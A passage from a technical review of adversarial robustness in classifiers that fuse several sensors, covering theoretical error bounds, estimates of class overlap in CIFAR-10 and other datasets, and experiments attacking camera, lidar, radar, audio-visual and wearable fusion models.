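Theorists disagree about whether redundancy, meaning extra measurements of the same thing, protects a classifier. In *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020) conclude that it does. Their attacker tries to minimize the mutual information between the altered input and the quantity of interest, meaning how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about that quantity. Like the attack behind the transport theorem, this attack does not depend on any particular classifier.

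The paper's main result on redundancy assumes that the source is a list of independent normal variables and that the data are weighted sums of them, with no sensor noise. The attacker can change the data by an average squared length of at most D in total. The data split into independent directions with strengths σᵢ, and the attacker uses Dᵢ of this total in each. Dᵢ is the same in every direction except where σᵢ² is smaller than that common amount. There, Dᵢ equals σᵢ², which is just enough to erase the signal. The information left is ½ Σ log(σᵢ²/Dᵢ).

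The simplest case is one variable, with a variance of 1, copied n times. The copies vary along a single direction, with σ² = n, and the remaining information is ½ log₂(n/D) bits. With a total budget of D = 0.25, one copy leaves 1 bit, four copies leave 2 and sixteen leave 3. This improvement comes entirely from the attacker having to spread a fixed budget over more copies. If the budget were 0.25 per copy, the total would be 0.25n, and exactly 1 bit would remain for any number of copies.

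The same assumption matters in the one-number example. If a Euclidean budget of 1 covers all the sensors together, the minimum error under attack is 3.4% with two sensors and 0.13% with four. If each sensor has its own budget of 1, the figures are 7.9% and 2.3%. Extra sensors still help in the second case because they average out random noise, which the theorem of Yi and colleagues leaves out. Which budget is appropriate depends on whether altering another sensor takes the attacker extra effort.

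They also calculated the remaining information for randomly generated weighted sums of 50 variables. With a budget of 2.5, it rose from about 6 to about 120 when the number of measurements increased from 5 to 45, and from about 150 to 200, or about a third, when the number increased from 55 to 95. The first increase is weak evidence for redundancy, because fewer than 50 measurements cannot determine 50 variables, so each new one adds information the others lack. The second increase is a better guide. These figures come from the formula and involve no trained classifiers.

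Another of their theorems lets the attacker alter a fixed subset of the variables without limit. The attacker does best to choose those with the largest variance, and the information in the rest survives. This looks far milder than the 50% error with two sensors because the theorem measures damage by mutual information, which describes what an ideal recipient could learn if they knew the attack's statistics, including which variables it had corrupted. A designer who has to fix a rule without that knowledge is much worse off.

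Redundant data also don't help a classifier that ignores them. In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to "feature compression", in which a network bases its decision on a few features of a much larger input and ignores the rest. Their argument assumes that signals from different classes are at least some minimum distance apart, so it excludes ambiguous objects. They propose checking whether the predicted class could plausibly have produced the full input. With several sensors, this check could reveal that one of them contradicts the predicted class.

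*One Bit Matters* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2018) makes the opposing claim that redundancy is a necessary condition for adversarial examples, and recommends reducing it. But the paper uses the word in a different sense. It calls a set of features redundant if the set contains more information than a minimal sufficient statistic, which is the smallest summary that keeps everything the input reveals about the class. In its introductory example, a small network decides whether two binary inputs are equal and also receives a third, irrelevant input. Of nine ways to set the third input's two connections, only cutting both gives the right answer in all eight cases. The others fail in four or six. This is good evidence for ignoring irrelevant inputs, but a second sensor that responds to the class is relevant.

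Their theorem is also too strong. It states that sufficient features cannot be minimal if adversarial examples exist. The sensor that always reads 0 for one class and 0.2 for the other is a counterexample. Its reading is already a minimal sufficient statistic, yet a change of just over 0.1 can alter some classifier's answer on any given object, and a change of 0.2 turns one class's reading into the other's. The proof builds a smaller summary by giving each adversarial reading the features of an ordinary one, but it doesn't show that the new summary keeps as much information about the class.

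Their experiments fit the narrower claim that robust networks may drop more irrelevant detail. Across networks trained on different proportions of attacked images, the estimated entropy of the final features fell as accuracy on attacked images rose. But the researchers measured the features on attacked images, so the lower entropy could also result from the networks resisting the attack.

With three sensors, compressing the readings to a minimal sufficient statistic would remove the defence. For equal normal sensors with independent noise, that statistic is the sum of the readings. Without an attack, the differences between the readings add no information about the class beyond the sum, so they are redundant under the definition of Wang and colleagues. But when an attacker can replace a reading, majority voting depends on those differences. A classifier that receives only the sum has a minimum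 attacked error of 50%, while one that receives all three readings can reach 6.7%.

### Relying on one modality

The figures for the best classifier assume that it weighs its sensors well. Training may not achieve this, especially when one modality is easier to learn from than the other. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse a common fusion design in which a separate network extracts features from each modality and a linear classifier combines them. For a correctly labelled object, let L be the lead of the true class over its nearest rival in the combined score. Let η₁ and η₂ be the most that one unit of change in each modality can alter that lead. Then every change with a Euclidean length below

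L / √(η₁² + η₂²)

leaves the answer unchanged. If the attacker can alter only the first modality, the safe distance is at least L/η₁.

Yang and colleagues split each η into two factors, the weight of the modality in the decision and the sensitivity of its features to changes in the input. Training tends to give more weight to the modality that separates the classes most easily. Once that modality works well enough, the network tends to learn little from the other, whose contribution to L stays small. If the preferred modality is also a sensitive one, its η is much larger. With L = 4, η₁ = 4 and η₂ = 0.5, the safe distance is at least 1 for an attack on the first modality, 8 for the second and 0.99 for a joint attack, so the second sensor adds almost no protection. These are lower bounds, and a real network may withstand larger changes.

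This theory concerns a trained model and assumes nothing about overlap or conditional independence. The weakness it describes can appear even when two sensors' readings would support a much more robust classifier. It also combines the changes to both modalities into one Euclidean distance, although a unit of change in a sound recording has no obvious equivalent in a picture.

The researchers tested the idea on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips that a network classifies by picture and sound. An ordinary jointly trained network labelled 64.3% of clips correctly. An attack of Euclidean size 1 on the picture alone reduced this to 61.6%, while an attack of the same size on the sound alone reduced it to 11.0%. Removing the sound reduced it only to 23.0%. The attacked sound did more damage because it supplied false evidence that the network relied on.

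Their remedy strengthens the weaker modality during training, then holds the feature networks fixed and adjusts the weights to enlarge the guaranteed safe distance. Combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy to 76.2% without an attack and 46.4% with the sound under attack, compared with 65.6% and 36.9% for adversarial training alone. Much of the original weakness therefore came from the training, but some of it remains. The improved network scored 62.6% when the sound was missing, so it would have done 16 points better under the sound attack without the microphone's input.

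## Measuring class overlap in real datasets

All the limits calculated so far assume known class-conditional distributions. For a real sensor, researchers have only a finite set of labelled readings, and they have tried several ways of measuring overlap from such sets. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, the results range from no overlap to an unavoidable error of about a third under a very small attack.

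### Distances between classes

The simplest measure is separation, the smallest distance between samples of different classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured it in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes). They used the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and found each image's exact nearest neighbour with a different label.

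| Dataset | Closest two training images from different classes | Closest test and training image from different classes | Budget that merges the closest pair | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

An attacker needs a budget of half the distance between two images to make them identical. For images from different classes, this exceeds the usual budget in every dataset. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value, so merging them would take a budget of 27 steps, compared with the usual 8. The minimum attacked error on these samples at the usual budgets is therefore zero.

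The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two identical images with different labels and one extremely noisy image. Including the duplicates reduces the separation to zero but adds only one unavoidable error. Separation depends entirely on the closest pair of images with different labels, so a single bad record can change it completely while hardly affecting the minimum error. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates with different labels and two very noisy images.

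Yang and colleagues also prove that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If readings from different classes are always at least 2r apart, the classifier can measure the distance from its input to the nearest possible reading of each class and pick the closest class. An unaltered reading is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier gives the right answer.

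They conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in data like these. As evidence, they found that the three most robust training methods they tested did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of them.

However, the classifier in the proof is built from every reading that each class can produce. If it is built from only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which can fail even when the classes are separated. A test photograph of a cat may be 0.22 from the nearest dog in the training set and even further from the nearest cat, so the rule would label it a dog. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the whole population.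 They expect close pairs from different classes to be rare because none appear in the test sets.

### Pairing off real images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied their transport theorem to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing. From each dataset they took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10. For each budget, they used a matching algorithm to pair off as many indistinguishable images as possible, which gives the minimum error under attack on the sample.

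In the maximum norm, the classes were so far apart that the bounds were uninformative, which agrees with the separation measurements. With Euclidean budgets, the researchers could compare the bound with the error of adversarially trained networks under attack. Without an attack, these networks labelled 99.9% of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images correctly, and 97% of the CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, they made more errors than the minimum set by the bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Training did not converge at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

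The gap was largest for CIFAR-10. Training failed at the smallest budget on this dataset, yet an attacker would need a much larger budget than on the other two to reduce the best classifier to guessing. Much of the networks' error under attack on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from training. The true gap may be even larger, since a stronger attack could cause more errors.

Bhagoji and colleagues infer that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. Part of the difference may arise because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, while images in the other two datasets have 784. Euclidean distances between images tend to grow with the number of values, whether or not the classes are easier to tell apart.

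### A proposed cap on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and provably still labels correctly under any attack within that limit. By their account, the best result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. A cap at 67.49% would explain why progress has been slow.

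The method first estimates each class's distribution by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on each sample image and adds up the bumps. Next, it spreads the probability at every point evenly over the region the attacker can reach from there, which usually makes the classes overlap more. Finally, it finds the best boundary between the spread-out classes and adds up two losses: all the probability close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push it across, and the ordinary error everywhere else.

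They also tested the method on Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped classes with known densities. With a budget of 0.15, spreading raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The cap was 85.72%, and a network with certified training reached 84.24%.

The calculation counts the attack twice, first by spreading the readings and again by discarding those near the boundary. For the noiseless sensor that returns 0 for class A and 0.2 for class B, the minimum attacked error is zero at a budget of 0.09. Spreading makes A's readings run from −0.09 to 0.09 and B's from 0.11 to 0.29. The formula then allows the attacker another 0.09 in each direction and counts every reading between 0.02 and 0.18 as an error. That range contains 39% of the spread-out readings, which caps accuracy at 61% when the true maximum is 100%. In the one-number example with a budget of 1, the formula gives a minimum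 error of 19.5%, while the exact minimum is 15.9%. The formula can therefore set the accuracy cap too low even when the densities are exactly right.

The densities for CIFAR-10 are also uncertain, because they depend on the width of the bumps. If the bumps for the sensor that returns 0 and 0.2 are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated Bayes error is 15.9%, although the true value is zero. Halving the width reduces the estimate to 2.3%. The paper's main text does not state the width used for CIFAR-10.

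A classifier had passed the cap five years earlier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports 68.2% certified accuracy at the same budget. Its classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of a network's answers. The larger the majority, the larger the change to the image that the vote can withstand. Because the vote uses random samples, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The result is also the best of many models, and it exceeds the cap by only 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance alone with 10,000 test images.

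Attack tests at a larger budget provide stronger evidence against the cap. The CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier had 71% accuracy under attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 steps. Any image that withstands 8 steps also withstands 2, so the network's accuracy at 2 steps must be at least as high. Nobody has certified the 71%, so a stronger attack might lower it, but to bring the network below the cap, that attack would have to defeat several per cent more of the images with changes of at most 2 steps.

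Other certified results are lower. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares seven ways of training voting classifiers at a single noise level and finds certified accuracies from 47.0% to 61.4% at the same budget. The 2019 paper's training method scores 59.1% in that comparison, nine points below that paper's best reported result. Training choices therefore change certified accuracy by more than the gap between the 2023 record and the supposed cap.

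Certified training has continued to improve on the same datasets. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a network to imitate an adversarially trained one while tightening the bounds used to certify it. They report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks. Imitating the other network's outputs gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than imitating its internal features. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses imitation and reports gains in line with the best earlier advances, with some extra computation. These gains show that earlier results were below the highest certified accuracy possible on these datasets.

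*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that have to withstand most changes within the budget instead of all. The Bayes error then limits accuracy much less, as if the attacker had a far smaller budget. This requirement suits random disturbances better than attacks, because an attacker looks for the few changes that succeed.

### Why the measurements conflict

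Zhang and Sun argue that classes can overlap even when image datasets are separated, because taking or compressing a photograph loses information. They are right that a separated sample can come from overlapping classes. In the one-number example, the Bayes error is 2.3%, but 2,000 readings from each class would almost certainly contain no two identical values, because the distributions are continuous. With a budget of zero, the transport bound on that sample is therefore zero, and collecting more readings would not change this.

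The problem is much worse when each reading has many values. Suppose that a sensor returns 3,072 independent values, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that both classes have exactly this distribution. The classes then overlap completely, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet in a sample of 25,000 readings from each class, the closest two readings from different classes would typically be about 0.92 apart in the maximum norm. By this measure, two identical classes look better separated than the digits in MNIST. Real pixels are far from independent, so photographs lie closer together than this, but measuring separation alone is still not enough to tell well-separated classes from a sparse sample.

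Density estimates turn a handful of isolated images into a continuous distribution by placing a bump of probability around each one, and the width of the bumps determines how much the classes overlap. Very narrow bumps reproduce the sample, with no overlap, while very wide ones make all classes look alike. Without an independent reason for choosing a width, such as a measurement of the sensor's noise, the estimated overlap is largely an assumption.

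### Disagreement between labellers

Asking many people to label the same image avoids both problems, because it shows directly whether the image can belong to more than one class. CIFAR-10H provides such labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses them to give each image a label uncertainty score from 0 to 2. If 60% of people choose the dataset's label and 30% choose the most popular alternative, the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. A score of 0 means everybody agrees with the dataset, and 2 means everybody chooses the same other label.

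More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. The 2% figure is inconsistent with the paper's count of about 400 images above 1.2, which would be 4% of the test set. The images that robust networks misclassify have average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with an average below 0.1 for all images, so networks and people tend to have trouble with the same images.

Zhang and Evans then estimate how robust a network could be if its ordinary mistakes resembled those of existing networks. The images a network misclassifies form a region, and an attacker succeeds whenever an image is within the budget of that region. They searched for a region that contained at least 8% of images, had an average score of at least 0.17, and had as few other images as possible within the budget. For a budget of 8 steps, they estimate that accuracy under attack could be at most about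 82%, or 90% without the score requirement. The best network at the time reached 66%, so even the lower estimate leaves a gap of 16 points that ambiguous images do not explain.

The 82% limit applies only to classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error and similarly ambiguous mistakes, so a more accurate network could exceed it. The search places boxes one at a time and may miss the best region, in which case the true limit is higher even for those classifiers.

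Another of their experiments suggests that the most ambiguous images account for only a small share of failures under attack. They let a robust network decline to answer on the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7. Its accuracy on the remaining images rose from 89.7% to 90.3% without an attack and from 59.5% to 60.4% under attack. These figures imply that the network had failed under attack on about 170 of the 200 excluded images, but those were only about 4% of its roughly 4,050 failures.

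Estimates of overlap based on human disagreement can also be too high, because a network may find information in a blurred picture that people miss. Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes errors of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are between 3.1% and 5.2%. Yet some networks correctly label over 99% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images, so even 3.1% is too high for the labels in that dataset.

### What a sample can establish

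A sample can give both a lower and an upper limit on the population's minimum attacked error. The transport bound computed on the sample gives the lower limit. On average, it is no higher than the population value, because the population's best classifier has the same expected error on the sample, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well. Certifying an already trained classifier's results on new readings gives the upper limit. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2 steps, the lower limit is close to zero, and the certified accuracy of 68.2% gives an upper limit of about 32%, plus or minus one point for sampling error.

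Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, show that it is difficult to attach a margin of error to the minimum itself when the attacker has a fixed budget, because a tiny inaccuracy in the data can halve the minimum. Suppose three equally common classes always read (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker can change the two numbers in a reading by a total of at most 1. The attacker can turn all three readings into (0, 0), so the minimum attacked error is two thirds. If the third reading moves left by any amount, however small, the attacker can make only the first two identical, and the minimum falls to one third.

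To avoid such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the fixed budget with a gradual penalty, such as (distance/ε)². The attacker gains 1 by causing an error, so a change larger than ε is never worthwhile because its penalty exceeds 1. Smaller changes also carry a penalty, which they don't under a fixed budget. The minimum under the gradual penalty is therefore never higher than the minimum attacked error for the same ε.

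With this cost, they prove two central limit theorems, which describe how estimates vary from one large sample to another. The first shows that the minimum calculated from n readings is approximately normally distributed around its own average, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. Since the loss on each reading lies between 0 and 1, the standard error for 4,000 readings is at most 0.8 percentage points. But the standard error doesn't measure how far that average is from the population value, so the classes can overlap substantially even when the sample estimate is near zero and its standard error is small.

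The second theorem does centre the estimate on a population value, but only after adding the same random noise to the sample and the population. It gives a valid margin of error for a noisier version of the sensor, which is useful if the noise is realistic, as it might be for an instrument whose noise engineers have measured. The noise has a similar effect to the bumps in a density estimate, but it does not bias the result because both sides of the comparison include it. Both theorems require the underlying transport problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes with continuous distributions, under some further conditions, but not for ten classes such as those in CIFAR-10.

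They also bound how much worse a classifier fitted to the sample can be than the best one for the population. For readings with d values, where d is at least 3, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size. Halving it takes about a thousand times as much data when d is 10, and 2^3072 times as much for CIFAR-10 photographs. The bound shrinks faster if the readings vary in far fewer directions than they have values, but someone would have to show that separately.

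All the real datasets measured here consist of small images, and their results do not carry over to radar, lidar, sound or wearable sensors. Each of these has its own noise and number of values per reading, and may need a different norm to describe what an attacker can change. Engineers who control the sensor, unlike researchers working with a fixed set of photographs, can leave an object in place and record thousands of readings of it. This measures the noise directly and gives a reason for choosing a particular amount of smoothing. The engineers would still need many different objects from each class, because repeated readings of one car do not show how cars differ from each other.

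## Experiments on classifiers that combine several sensors

An ideal classifier with good independent sensors keeps most of its accuracy when an attacker slightly alters one of them. Trained fusion networks often do much worse. In these experiments, researchers edit the captured data, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the network's error and trims the total change to stay within a set size limit.

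### One altered input out of three

In 2021, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* tested object detectors on KITTI, a set of driving recordings. Each detector received a colour image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one calculated from a pair of cameras, and drew boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The attacker knew the whole network and could change every value in one of the three inputs by up to 16 levels on a 256-level scale, using ten rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD). The table gives average precision for cars, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

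| Detector | No attack | Colour image attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fusion, joining the features | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Standard fusion, averaging the outputs | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Gated fusion with adversarial training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Detector without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

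Standard fusion fails almost completely when one of the three inputs is attacked, although the other two are enough for a score above 90. Even one input is nearly enough. In the paper's supplementary materials, Yang, Lin and colleagues report unattacked scores of 92.9 for the colour image alone, 87.0 for lidar and 88.3 for stereo depth. The untouched inputs still contained the information needed to find the cars, so most of the failure comes from how the network combined the inputs.

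One altered input can outweigh two unaltered ones because each input passes through its own feature network before fusion, and these networks can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features. At the fusion step, the attack then resembles replacing a whole reading, which defeats any rule that simply adds up its inputs.

### Finding the odd input

Odd-one-out fusion tries to identify the altered input and leave it out. The researchers first train the three feature networks on unaltered data and freeze them. A small additional network, the odd-one-out network, compares the three sets of features and outputs four probabilities: one for each input being the altered one, and one for no alteration. Beside it are four small fusion networks. Three of them each ignore a different input, and the fourth uses all three. The detector works from the weighted average

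z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄,

where e₁ is the output of the fusion network that ignores the first input, o₁ is the probability that somebody has altered that input, and so on. The last term belongs to the network that uses everything. If the odd-one-out network is 95% sure that the lidar map is false, 95% of the weight goes to the fusion network that ignores lidar.

During training, the researchers attack each example's three inputs one at a time, targeting the complete current detector with every attack. The odd-one-out network learns to identify which input was altered, while the fusion networks learn to detect the objects despite the attack. On KITTI, this training updates 6.8 million parameters and leaves the 201 million in the feature networks unchanged.

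The trained odd-one-out network identified the altered input in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The defence depends heavily on this step. In a control experiment with a random odd-one-out network, the score for cars was 90.1 without an attack but 17.9, 1.8 and 1.1 when the colour image, lidar and stereo depth, respectively, were attacked. The apparent loss of ordinary accuracy in the table may be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of detector for equally long on three splits of the data, the standard detector scored 92.8 (standard deviation 1.3) and the odd-one-out detector scored 91.3 (standard deviation 2.7).

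Odd-one-out fusion works less well when the inputs carry different information. On EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras, the network classified actions such as "cut onion" from picture, motion and sound. Standard fusion classified 30.2% of clips correctly without an attack and none when any single input was attacked. Under the same single-input attacks, odd-one-out fusion classified 16.8% to 22.1% correctly, while networks that did not use the attacked input reached 21.9% to 25.6%. The odd-one-out network missed more than a quarter of the attacks on the picture and wrongly flagged about a third of the unaltered clips as attacked.

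These results may overstate how well the defence works, since the attack used only ten rounds of PGD and a longer search could find more damaging changes. The three inputs also come from fewer than three independent sensors. On KITTI, the stereo depth map is calculated from camera images, so an attacker who controls the cameras could alter both inputs consistently and make the lidar appear to be the inconsistent one. On EPIC-Kitchens, the motion input likewise comes from the video frames.

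### Camera with lidar, colour with thermal

Many vehicles have only two types of sensor that can detect the same object, so the odd-one-out idea has no majority to rely on. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) nevertheless reach a more favourable conclusion about two sensors. They trained detectors on camera images and lidar data from Waymo's self-driving cars and tested them on 202 frames. "Early" fusion adds the lidar data to the image as extra channels before any processing. "Late" fusion extracts features from each sensor separately and joins them near the end.

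Without an attack, mean average precision was 36.1 for early fusion, 35.0 for late fusion, 32.2 for the camera alone and 23.8 for lidar alone. Under PGD attacks on the camera, the fused detectors were generally more accurate than the camera-only detector. Under attacks that moved the lidar points in space, they were far more accurate than the lidar-only detector. Early fusion had a clear advantage over late fusion when the attacker could change the whole image, but almost none when the attacker could change only the lidar or the pixels inside the boxes around cars.

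Wang and colleagues adversarially trained the early-fusion detector against changes of up to 2 colour steps anywhere in the image. Its score on unaltered data fell from 36.1 to 20.0, and it became much easier to fool through the lidar. Unexpectedly, it also became less robust to most attacks on the image, the input that the training was meant to protect. Training on lidar attacks that moved points by up to 0.3 metres helped against attacks on the whole point cloud, but usually made the detector less robust to attacks on the camera image.

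The researchers suggest that the detectors adapted too closely to an unrealistically strong attacker. After training on whole-image attacks, one detector drew a box around a car that was far too large to show where the car ended. Training with changes only inside the cars' boxes did less harm. In the lidar version, the early-fusion score on unaltered data was 33.8, compared with 30.1 after training on the whole point cloud. Training on both sensors together avoided some of the side effects but improved robustness only slightly.

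*Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested MFNet, a network that combines images from a colour camera and a thermal camera. MFNet assigns every pixel of a street scene to one of nine classes, including "background". Its mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted and true regions coincide, was about 38 out of 100 without an attack and fell under PGD.

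| Attacked input | Budget 10 of 255 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 19.9 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Thermal | 20.8 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| Both | 13.2 | 10.4 | 10.3 |

A network that labelled every pixel "background" would get one of the nine classes entirely right and the rest wrong, for a mean class accuracy of 11.1%. MFNet did almost no better under joint attacks with budgets of 20 and 40, scoring 11.2% and 11.1%. Attacking only the colour image and leaving the thermal image intact lowered its accuracy to 11.7% at a budget of 40.

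At the smallest attack budget, the true damage is probably greater than the table shows. A one-step attack on the colour image reduced the score to 15.8, but PGD, which should do at least as well, reduced it only to 19.9, which suggests that PGD was poorly tuned. Yu and colleagues also conclude that fusion was as vulnerable as a single modality, but their tables include no single-modality network for comparison.

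### Networks that lean on one modality

A fused network may be hard to fool through one sensor because it hardly uses that sensor. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) trained a network on video clips from Kinetics-Sounds. It classified 86.5% of unaltered clips correctly. A PGD attack on the sound with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 85.6%, while an attack on the picture with the same budget reduced it to 6.6%. Attacking both reduced it to 5.0%.

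Yang, Wei and colleagues, whose analysis of modality preference appears above, found the reverse on the same collection, with sound the more vulnerable modality. The two studies used different networks and attack sizes, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But if the data alone determined which modality was more vulnerable, both studies should have found the same one, so training evidently has a large influence on which modality an attacker should choose.

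Two recent papers extend this work to other networks. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports PGD attacks of equal strength on one modality at a time in HighMMT, a network that accepts many kinds of data. Some modalities were much more vulnerable than others. To stop an attacker from concentrating on the weakest, the paper proposes penalising the network's sensitivity to all its modalities together during training. *SoundBreak* (2026) tests three models that answer questions using video, sound and text. Changes to the sound alone degraded their answers, but an attack designed for one model often failed on another. These failures again suggest that the weaknesses belong to particular trained models.

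In an earlier experiment on EPIC-Kitchens, by contrast, attacks did transfer. Yang and colleagues designed attacks against single-input classifiers, then applied them to the fused network without knowing how it combined its inputs. With standard fusion, the network classified fewer than 1% of actions correctly. However, the single-input classifiers shared their feature networks with it, so the attacker already knew the fused network's most fragile component.

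*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, published in October 2026, is the main update for vehicles. It uses nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, to test two object detectors and three systems that estimate distance. Each test disturbed only one sensor, either by blurring or distorting the camera images or by giving radar points false distances, adding ghost points or removing real ones.

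The strongest Gaussian blur reduced the mean average precision of CRN, the better of the two detectors, from 47.3 to 35.3. The worst radar disturbance, distance errors of 200%, reduced CRN's score from 57.5 to 53.0. The camera and radar tests started from different unattacked scores, so only the drops are comparable. For one of the distance estimators, vertical motion blur raised the mean error from 2.0 to 10.4, and the worst radar disturbance raised it to 2.3.

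The researchers attribute this to how the systems use radar. Detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image, keep only the radar points that match those proposals, and give doubtful points little weight. This protects them against false radar points, but it also means radar contributes little when the camera fails.

The camera attacks may have harmed the detectors more than the scores suggest. Almost every kind of blur lowered both detectors to about 75% of their original score, after which stronger blur made little difference. nuScenes has six cameras, and the researchers altered only the front one. If the score includes objects seen by the other five, a drop to 75% could mean that the detectors missed nearly everything in front of the car.

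The blurs and false points followed fixed rules and were not optimised, as a PGD attack is. The small effect of the radar disturbances is therefore weak evidence that radar is safe from a determined attacker.

### Wearable sensors and criticality

In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) gave the attacker less information. Their network recognises 12 activities, such as walking and cycling, from motion sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, and a heart sensor on the chest. The attacker has hacked only the ankle device and cannot see the other two devices' readings. A second network, the generator, turns the ankle readings into false ones meant to make the first network classify them as an activity the attacker has chosen.

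When the researchers trained the generator on real data from all three devices, more than half of the attacks succeeded for every pair of true and chosen activities. Every attempt to make the classifier label arm raising as knee bending succeeded. The success rate fell when the generator had to rely on estimates of the chest and wrist readings. It fell most when those estimates came from data on only three people, though some pairs remained easy to attack even then.

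The other sensors should have been able to prevent many of these errors. A recogniser using only the chest device correctly identified 98% of walking and 100% of stair climbing. But the attack may have been quite strong. The only figure given for the perturbation budget is an ε of 0.3, listed among the generator's training settings, and it doesn't show how far the readings moved. Kurniawan and colleagues note that the false readings were very different from normal ones, so checking that the devices agree might catch them.

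Such a check helps only if the remaining sensors can still tell the activities apart. In 2024, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, proposed a measure of this called criticality. A designer first groups the sensors that one attacker might capture together, for example because they run the same software. The criticality of a group g for classes i and j is

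C_g(i, j) = the average probability given to class j for objects of class i when the network ignores group g.

A value near 1 means that without these sensors the network gives j a high probability when the true class is i. Calculating this value requires a network that can work with any subset of its inputs. The researchers set the missing inputs to zero and scale up the rest to compensate. They also let the network give high probabilities to several classes at once, and penalise it 20 times more for omitting the true class than for including a false one.

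For most pairs of activities, criticality was close to zero. However, walking had a criticality of 0.91 for stair climbing without the ankle device, and sitting had a criticality of 0.97 for standing without the wrist device. The measure depends on direction. Without the ankle device, stair climbing had a criticality of only 0.21 for walking. Kurniawan and colleagues advise designers to find the pairs whose confusion would matter, add sensors where criticality is high, and recalculate it.

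Criticality is useful for finding weak spots. A high value does not prove that information is missing, because the uneven penalty inflates the probabilities. If a class is the true one with probability q, the output that minimises the training loss is 20q/(1 + 19q). An output of 0.91 corresponds to a true probability of about one third, and an output of 0.5 to about 5%. This inflation may explain the conflict with the earlier experiment, in which the chest device alone could distinguish walking from stair climbing almost perfectly.

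The paper does not test the measure against attacks. Several rows for the chest device are identical to those for the ankle, which looks like a copying error. A low criticality guarantees little unless the system can identify the hacked group in time to ignore it.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what "more robust" means. Li and colleagues also compared their fused network with a sound-only network on AudioSet, a large collection of video clips labelled with sounds.

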